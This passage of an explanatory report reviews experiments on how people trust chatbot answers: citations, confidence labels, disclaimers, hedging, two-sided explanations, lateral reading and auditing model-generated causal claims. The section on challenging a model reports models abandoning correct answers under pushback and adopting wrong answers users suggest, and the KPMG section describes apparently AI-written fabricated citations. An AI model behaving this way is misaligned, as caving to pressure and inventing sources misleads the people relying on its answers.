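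Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The researchers favour the explanation that doubt led participants to check, though finding an irrelevant citation may also have reduced their trust. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, but they didn't become noticeably more suspicious of later answers.

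Moving the mouse over a number is a very light check, since it reveals only an address and could happen by accident. The experiment measured trust, not over-reliance, because participants chose their own questions and nobody graded the answers for accuracy. Participants also had no particular reason to care whether an answer was right, so they may have checked less than someone deciding about a treatment would.

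### What models know and what people think they know

A model often gives some possible answers a much higher probability than others, but the user normally sees only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those hidden probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

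The researchers measured a calibration gap, which is the difference in how well the two sets of probabilities match the model's actual accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers also measured a discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well the two sets distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one when the models gave their usual explanations. Guessing would give 50%.

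| Model and questions | Model's hidden probability (%) | Participants' estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75 | 59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, short-answer trivia | 78 | 59 |

The calibration gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions explains less of the participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, and newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but people have not necessarily become better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

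The confidence a model states is also different from the probability it assigns internally to an answer. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, stated confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A reader who asks "How sure are you?" may therefore not get the information that Steyvers and colleagues extracted.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. The wording of the model's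 uncertainty also affected their confidence, and some of the remedies researchers have tried are based on this effect.

Other experiments also found that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people judged more answers correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations that argued only in favour of the answer produced a particularly high rate of false trust. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by language models shifted the ratings both up and down, even though people need little help with such questions.

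### Why a mechanism can persuade

Explanations of causal claims often include a mechanism, a series of steps by which the cause is supposed to produce the effect. For hormones, the steps might be that oestrogen lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol, that high LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, and that hormones therefore prevent heart attacks. The first two statements are true, but the randomised trial found no protection against heart attacks, even though the third statement seems to follow from the first two and fits the nurses' results. Tablets can affect the body in many ways, so one beneficial effect doesn't determine the overall result.

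*Treating symptoms or root causes* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people preferred explanations that spelled out the mechanism and felt they understood them better. This preference matters more when the facts are hard to check. In a review of earlier research, *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that uncertain people who can't easily verify an explanation tend to judge it by its coherence, fluency and sources instead of its accuracy.

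A theoretical paper, *Causal Persuasion* (2026), offers another reason. It models a speaker who chooses which variables to mention and how to connect them, and a listener who already accepts the correlation. For example, both may agree that educated people earn more, but disagree about whether education raises earnings, higher earnings lead to more education, or ability increases both. Repeating the correlation doesn't help the speaker, who has to present an explanation that fits the data and rules out the others.

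The cholesterol explanation doesn't rule out confounding by health or income. But a reader who has followed its three sensible steps may not think of income, and the answer may not mention it.

A long mechanism may also be less convincing than a short one. *Treating symptoms or root causes* notes that when researchers add the steps of a mechanism to a causal diagram, people sometimes infer that the link is indirect and judge it weaker or less certain.

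These effects of mechanisms are still largely untested in chatbot answers. A direct test would show two groups the same causal claims from a model, some true and some false, and include a mechanism for only one group. None of the experiments above did this. Steyvers and colleagues came closest by comparing answers with and without an explanation, but their questions covered many subjects, and an explanation of a trivia answer usually isn't a mechanism. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. That experiment covered true and false claims in general, so it gives reason to suspect but doesn't establish that false mechanisms would persuade people too.

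### The KPMG report

Unchecked claims can also reach people who never used a chatbot. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, investigators found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

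The investigators then compared the claims with the 33 sources they could find. Of these, 12 supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. The evidence cited for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents appeared to be a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI. In another source, about a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were human employees.

By then, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it in their answers. A reader who checked one of those answers would have found a real report by a well-known firm, and would have discovered the problem only by following the report's own citations.

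The *Financial Times* confirmed errors that GPTZero had found in KPMG's report, and several organisations in the case studies disputed what the report said about them. According to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, the bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways said the description of it was "not accurate". KPMG removed the report in June 2026, about eight months after publication, while it reviewed how the report was produced.

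GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool wrote the citations and much of the case studies, because the errors were consistent and typical of language models. That seems likely, but it is an inference, and GPTZero sells software for detecting such errors. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) includes a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that presents this suspicion as fact. The disputed claims were about which companies use AI, but a causal claim, such as that a drug prevents strokes, could spread in the same way.

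### Readers who do check

Many people report being more careful than these examples suggest. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% selectively and 11% never. A quarter said they checked more when a mistake would matter more. One participant trusted ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it for important and complex questions on unfamiliar subjects.

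These figures probably overstate how much people check. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and during the survey they showed them an example of an invented answer, which some participants found alarming. Some who claimed to verify everything described relying on chatbot summaries without checking them. Larger surveys that Ryser and colleagues cite found less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without verifying it. In another, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

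The surveys and the citation experiment can be reconciled. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, though they checked fewer than 10% of the answers, so many of them could truthfully have said that they check selectively.

Some evidence also suggests that people are wary of medical answers from language models. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by Mendel and colleagues in which users considered language models less reliable than search engines for health questions. This suggests that someone asking about hormones may be more cautious than a participant paid a few dollars to answer trivia questions. But because the study compares two sources of health information, it doesn't show that people doubt chatbots more about health than about other subjects.

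Caution alone doesn't make people right. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer and then answered each question themselves, using only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

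## Disclaimers, confidence labels and displayed sources: what changes reliance

Developers and researchers have tried to make readers more careful by adding warnings to answers, softening their wording, labelling them with a confidence level and displaying sources. Any of these might reduce the number of wrong answers people accept. But a warning that made people reject every answer would do that too, so the number of right answers they still accept matters just as much.

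Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and readers accept 90% of each kind. The table compares this case with two hypothetical remedies. A general warning lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers to 70%. A more selective display lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 50% and leaves acceptance of right ones at 90%.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Ratio of the two rates |
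|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 63 | 27 | 1.0 |
| General warning | 49 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Selective display | 63 | 15 | 1.8 |

The warning prevents 6 errors but leads readers to reject 14 right answers. It is therefore worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The display prevents 12 errors without leading readers to reject any additional right answers.

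The last column is a measure that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, call the appropriate reliance ratio:

ratio = share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted

A ratio of 1 means that people accept right and wrong answers equally often, so the general warning hasn't helped them tell the two apart. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, follows the same pattern, staying at 30% with the warning and falling to 19% with the display. The ratio can be misleading on its own. Readers who accept 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones have a ratio of 2, but the chatbot is almost useless to them, so it is best to look at both acceptance rates as well.

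### General disclaimers

In an online experiment by Bo and colleagues, 400 Americans each answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to plain advice or one of three altered versions. The first ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The second highlighted words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. The third argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

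| Advice | Right advice followed (%) | Wrong advice followed (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58 | 37 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer had the best result. The other two versions reduced reliance on wrong advice even more, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often. That drop could be due to chance. The highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

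This is still fairly weak evidence for disclaimers. The p-value for the improvement in the ratio was 0.04, so a disclaimer with no effect would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. It was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of the ratio, since the researchers tested three versions and scored the jar task in three ways. The disclaimer did not clearly improve the ratio on the jar task, and the groups did not clearly differ in how many logic questions they finally got right.

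Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session of about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message, as they do with frequent false alarms. A disclaimer can also backfire, since some of the 52 people surveyed in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) took it as a sign of honesty.

Models have largely stopped writing medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one. Across all the models, only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions,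 which often involve cause and effect, had a disclaimer.

These figures include only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. The researchers also used the models through programming interfaces, which would not show any permanent notice displayed in the chatbot apps. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

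Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. They did not test whether disclaimers change what readers do, and the logic experiment gives only limited reason to expect that they would. Adapting the disclaimer seems the more promising part of the recommendation, because the same notice on every answer can't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

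### Hedged wording

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with a model's help. They found that participants relied less on the model's wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves when the model expressed uncertainty, particularly in the first person, as in the paper's title.

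Small changes in the wording of an answer can have a large effect on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". A developer might easily treat the last two phrases as equivalent, but people relied on "quite sure" far more often. The rate was 68% for "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence. All the rates are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

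Hedging helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model hedges a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Take the same 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and suppose that readers accept 90% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones. If the model hedges 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, readers accept 58 right answers and 17 wrong ones, so they accept right answers at about 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones. If it hedges 30 answers at random, readers accept about 52 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and the two rates are equal, as with the general warning.

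In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, models' stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a serious problem for causal claims. Telling such a model to express its doubts may just make it hedge more often, without showing which answers are wrong.

Reliance also depends on cues other than the hedge. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied 30% more on models they perceived as more competent, and 10% more when the question involved a calculation. The study also examined greetings that convey warmth or competence, such as "I'm happy to help!" The same hedge may therefore reduce reliance less in a product with a reputation for expertise.

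### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. Each of the 308 American participants answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and the sources with Perplexity.

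| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 1.04 |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the changes from one row to the next are more informative than the levels themselves. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a display should if it is to help people tell them apart.

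Whether it is better to show only sources or both depends on how accurate the model is. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants got 52.6% of the questions right when they saw only sources and 51.5% when they saw both. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, those figures would be about 69% and 74%. Showing both would give better results once the model was right more than about 57% of the time, because people who saw only sources would then lose more right answers by doubting the model than they would gain by catching its errors. However, people who saw both would still accept more of the wrong answers.

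Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and participants opened a source for only 25.8% of the answers that had any. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have done better because they were more careful.

The sources were also better than readers can usually expect. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Cited pages often don't support the claims they are cited for, as the test of 14 research agents showed, and citations can raise trust even when few people check them. The benefit Kim and colleagues found may therefore shrink or disappear when the sources are poor.

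Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For the question about Brazil, for example, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts roughly half of the continent's people in Brazil. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. People still accepted these answers most of the time, which is worrying because checking the one about Brazil takes a single division.

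Causal answers can contain contradictions of this kind too. An answer might include the claim that hormones prevent heart attacks, but cite a trial in which the hormone group had more of them. Highlighting the conflict would give the reader a specific reason to doubt that answer without casting doubt on all the others.

### Confidence labels

Labels are easier to notice than hedges, but people may not agree on what they mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about a label reading "85%" or "high confidence". Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched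 between meanings during the interview.

How a reader interprets a confidence label of 85% affects whether they have reason to check the answer. A reader who takes it as a probability should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, but one who thinks it means "already checked" has no reason to look further. For a causal claim, the label could also be taken to describe the strength of the research. A model could express high confidence that most papers report a benefit even though the evidence for it is weak.

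Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, 94.7% of whom said they checked answers some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources provided. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods, yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people in June 2025. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing extra. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

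On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers higher than wrong ones by about the same small margin, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a drug at five times the correct dose. Once participants knew whether an answer was correct, the type of label no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

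It isn't surprising that the effect disappeared once people knew the truth, since they no longer needed the label. In ordinary use, readers have to judge an answer before they know whether it is right, so the first ratings matter more, and the effect on those was small. The experiment also could not show whether accurate labels help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether an answer was right.

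Two further features of the design limit the results. People looked at a single static screenshot and had no decision to make, which gave them little reason to study a label. They trusted the medical answers least, but both versions of the medical answer ended by advising them to consult a professional. That advice, along with the higher stakes, may explain part of the difference between topics.

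A wrong confidence label can also reduce trust later. Trust fell more when people learned that a high-confidence answer was wrong than when they learned that a low-confidence answer was right. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should set confidence labels conservatively. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but labels that are too cautious on every answer have the same weakness as a general warning.

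### Arguments for and against the answer

Explanations usually support the answer, so one remedy is to show the case against it too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports a May 2026 experiment that tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

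| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 1.44 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 1.29 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 1.39 |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right ones than people who saw no explanation. The researchers conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support "only", because people who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the improvement was smaller.

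The whole pattern could also be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about that size, and the researchers report no significance tests for it. Participants who said they did not know how to solve a problem are probably the closest to a lay reader with a medical question. They judged slightly more answers correctly with the full reasoning (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%).

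Two-sided explanations are still worth trying on causal claims, because an argument against the claim can include the confounder or the reversed direction that a plausible mechanism leaves out. For hormones, the confounders would be that the women who took them were leaner and smoked less. But almost any causal claim is open to some objection, unlike the provably correct answer to an exam problem. If a model gave a weak objection as much space as a strong one, readers might start to doubt well-established claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

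### Claims beside their evidence

A more demanding approach is to show readers which parts of an answer have support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this for answers about scientific papers. A model breaks the papers into claims with their evidence. The system then breaks the chatbot's answer into claims and matches them to those in the papers. The reader can see which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

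The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one using PaperTrail and one using an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. They measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that someone left the draft as it was. The calculation ignores common words such as "the".

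| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail, but their behaviour did not change. Those who trusted the model more edited its draft less when they used the ordinary interface (a correlation of 0.57), but trust and editing were almost unrelated when they used PaperTrail (0.06).

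Time pressure probably explains part of this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and some participants found the screen cluttered. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Someone looking up a treatment on a phone may be just as hurried and will usually know less about research than a NASA engineer.

On this measure of reliance, a person who checked every claim, found the draft accurate and left it alone would get the same score as someone who never read it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also did not measure whether the edits corrected errors, so PaperTrail may have improved some edits without changing their number. With only 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in behaviour. It still shows that a drop in trust is poor evidence of a drop in reliance, so label experiments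 that measured only ratings call for caution.

### A general warning and a specific one

The remedies that looked most selective, such as real sources and visible contradictions, gave readers information about one particular answer. A warning could do the same. Suppose a chatbot says, without citing anything, that starting hormones around menopause prevents heart disease. A general warning might read:

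> This answer may contain mistakes and is not medical advice. Please check important information.

A specific one would name the missing source, the type of study behind the claim, and what would change the verdict:

> This answer gives no source for the claim that hormones prevent heart disease. The main support comes from observational studies, in which women chose whether to take hormones, so those who took them may have been healthier to begin with. A large randomised trial found no clear benefit, even for women less than ten years past menopause. The claim would be much stronger if a new trial randomly assigned women to start hormones around menopause and found fewer heart attacks.

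The second warning is specific to this claim, while the first would fit any medical answer, right or wrong. The second also gives readers something to do, such as asking for the source or checking for a newer trial. It doesn't use the word "confidence", so readers don't have to guess whether a number refers to the model or to the research.

Some parts of the specific warning are easier to get right than others. Ordinary software can detect that an answer has no link. A model can also identify the study type fairly reliably if it has the paper, since models in the test by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues rarely misjudged whether researchers had randomised the supposed cause. A model working from memory is much less dependable, as Wang and Chen found when they asked GPT-5 to rate the quality of evidence. Explaining what would change the verdict is probably the hardest part, because it requires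 knowing which doubts matter most. A developer could start with the missing source and the study type, and have an expert write the last part for common questions.

None of the experiments in this section tested a warning like this on causal claims. The closest wording comes from Warren and colleagues, whose low-confidence medical answer included a statement that not all the sources agreed. But that answer was about a drug's dose, and the researchers measured only readers' impressions. The other experiments also suggest reasons the specific warning might fail. It is four or five times as long as the general one, so hurried readers may skip it, and others may take the detail as proof that the answer was carefully researched.

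A proper test would show people true and false causal claims with either no warning, the general warning or the specific one, and ask them to make a decision with something at stake. The specific warnings would have to describe the actual evidence for each claim, including strong evidence where it exists. The researchers would report acceptance of true and false claims separately. They would need about 400 independent judgements of false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of those claims from 50% to 40%. That is roughly four times as many as the experiment on two-sided explanations had.

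## Checking one claim as a reader, and auditing many as a publisher

Until someone tests warnings like these, readers have to check causal claims themselves, and most will spend a few minutes at most. A publisher of thousands of model-generated claims can't check each one carefully either, but can measure how many are wrong.

### A short check for one claim

The steps below run from cheapest to most expensive, and many checks can stop early.

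| Step | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim | Write down who it covers, the cause, the comparison and the outcome | The claim is too vague to restate, or the answer wouldn't change any decision |
| 2. Look for a systematic review | Search the Cochrane Library or PubMed for the cause and the outcome | A recent review answers the same question. Use its conclusion and evidence grade instead of the model's |
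| 3. Open one cited source | Choose the source behind the most important part of the answer and find the passage | The source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Treat the answer as unsourced |
| 4. Identify the study type | Find out how people came to be in each group | People chose for themselves, so treat the claim as an association for now. Or the trial was randomised and little depends on the answer, so accept it for now |
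| 5. Ask an expert | Take the restated claim and the source to a doctor, pharmacist or researcher | Skip this step unless a mistake would be costly or hard to undo |

The search in step 2 is much easier if the reader first restates "hormones protect the heart" to specify which hormones and which women. For a well-studied treatment, the reader can often stop after step 2.

Step 3 tests only one citation. In the test of 14 research agents, many cited pages did not support the claims they were cited for, so one citation that passes is weak evidence that the others would. No study in this section tested the five steps as a sequence.

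### Reading laterally

Step 2 is a form of lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what independent sources say about it. *ReadProbe* (2023) describes how the researchers Wineburg and McGrew identified the technique by watching students, historians and professional fact-checkers judge online information. The others stayed on the page, but the fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs and searched, and they reached more accurate judgements in less time.

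Many schools and libraries teach checklists instead, such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* points out that these checklists encourage close reading of the original page. Close reading is a poor way to check a chatbot's answers, because the wrong ones can be as fluent as the right ones. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes SIFT, a more suitable routine: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context.

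People can learn lateral reading, though the size of the benefit varies. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) cites a district-wide field study in which lessons in high school government classes significantly improved students' judgements of credibility. Results for adults are weaker. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults in which training produced small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the control group, and the differences between them were no longer clear.

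*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* tested a pop-up with tips for people judging science posts on social media. It found evidence that lateral reading helped, but participants could ignore the tips, so the pop-up was only indirectly linked to lateral reading.

Lateral reading is also limited for causal claims because it tests a source's reputation better than a study's design. NARST's *Science Education for the Internet Age* describes lessons that taught students to look for conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus. The nurses' study of hormones would probably have done well on all three in 2000. A reader who searched again after 2002 would have found the randomised trial, so it helps to look specifically for newer and stronger studies.

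Using a chatbot to do the searching may also make readers worse at judging claims on their own. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, MIT News) describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines with images. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but those who relied on AI became 15% worse at detecting it without help.

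### Why "are you sure?" is a weak check

Asking the same model "Are you sure?" takes even less effort than searching, but it adds no evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked this question.

Newer models react very differently when their answers are challenged. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two separate ways. The table shows how many answers were correct.

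| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

A challenge can also lead a model to fix a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when it helps on balance. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and the cave rate is the share of right answers that it abandons:

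break-even accuracy = correction rate ÷ (correction rate + cave rate)

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only if its starting accuracy is below its break-even accuracy. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, GPT-5.2 fixed 6 of its 67 wrong answers (9%) and abandoned 72 of its 133 right ones (54%), which puts its break-even accuracy at 14%. Its starting accuracy was 66.5%, so the challenge made it less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro started at 84.5%, below its break-even accuracy of 95%, and the challenge made it more accurate.

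Lee found that small open models benefited more from being challenged when they could reason at greater length. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (words or parts of words) in reply to a challenge, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Even then, for every 1,000 questions, the model corrected about 147 wrong answers and replaced about 90 right ones with wrong ones, so a reader who sees an answer change can't tell which has happened.

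A model's reasoning may help a reader spot a wrong answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that reasoning models under repeated pushback often changed their final answer to a wrong one while their reasoning stayed correct.

Supplying evidence corrects a model's errors more often than expressing doubt does. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested 81 wrong trivia answers that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Further requests corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. In tests with retrieved text, a sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors, while a sentence without it corrected at most 12% by the main scoring method.

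Models also adopt wrong answers that users suggest. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, models were 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give an answer when the user's objection named it. The safest follow-up is therefore to paste in a passage from a source and ask whether it supports the claim, without hinting at the answer. None of these experiments used causal claims about treatments. Even so, longer reasoning can't make up for a trial report that the model was never given.

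### What a published entry should record

A publisher might use a model to fill a database of treatments and their effects, or to draw a causal map, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Every arrow looks the same whether a large trial or a single interview supports it, so the record for each entry has to state the kind of evidence. The example uses the hormone trial.

| Field | What to record | Example |
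|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Population, cause, comparison, outcome, direction and, if known, size | In mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79, a daily tablet of oestrogen plus progestin does not prevent coronary heart disease, compared with a placebo |
| Passage | The exact words, and an identifier for the document | The sentence with the final hazard ratio of 1.24 (0.97 to 1.60), and the article's DOI |
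| Study type | How people came to be in each group | Randomised, placebo-controlled trial |
| Evidence grade | The grade, the grading system and who applied it | "Not yet graded" until a reviewer has applied GRADE |
| Model and date | Full version name, date, prompt and unedited output | The version that extracted the claim, and the day it did so |
| Checked by | Names, dates and each person's mark before discussion | Two reviewers and their separate marks |

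The entry also needs a verdict, with more options than true and false. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) adds "uncertain" for claims with relevant evidence that doesn't settle the matter. Its "refute" label covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims with no real evidence. A public database should separate those two, because most readers would take "refuted" to mean that researchers tested the claim and it failed.

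A causal map also has to distinguish what a source claims from what the evidence supports. *Research on the ability of LLMs to detect causal claims* (2025), by Causal Map, a company that makes such maps, warns that a fluently worded causal claim may still be false.

Leaving out the model and date can mean losing or redoing work later. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused 360 review sessions whose files contained no unedited model output. For one set of reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the whole set. With complete records, a publisher can find the entries that a faulty model or prompt produced and recheck only those.

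### Auditing a sample

An audit estimates the error rate of the whole collection from a random sample. The sample has to be random because entries that people notice or complain about are unlikely to be typical. Reviewers check each sampled entry against its source, splitting the claim into parts as described earlier.

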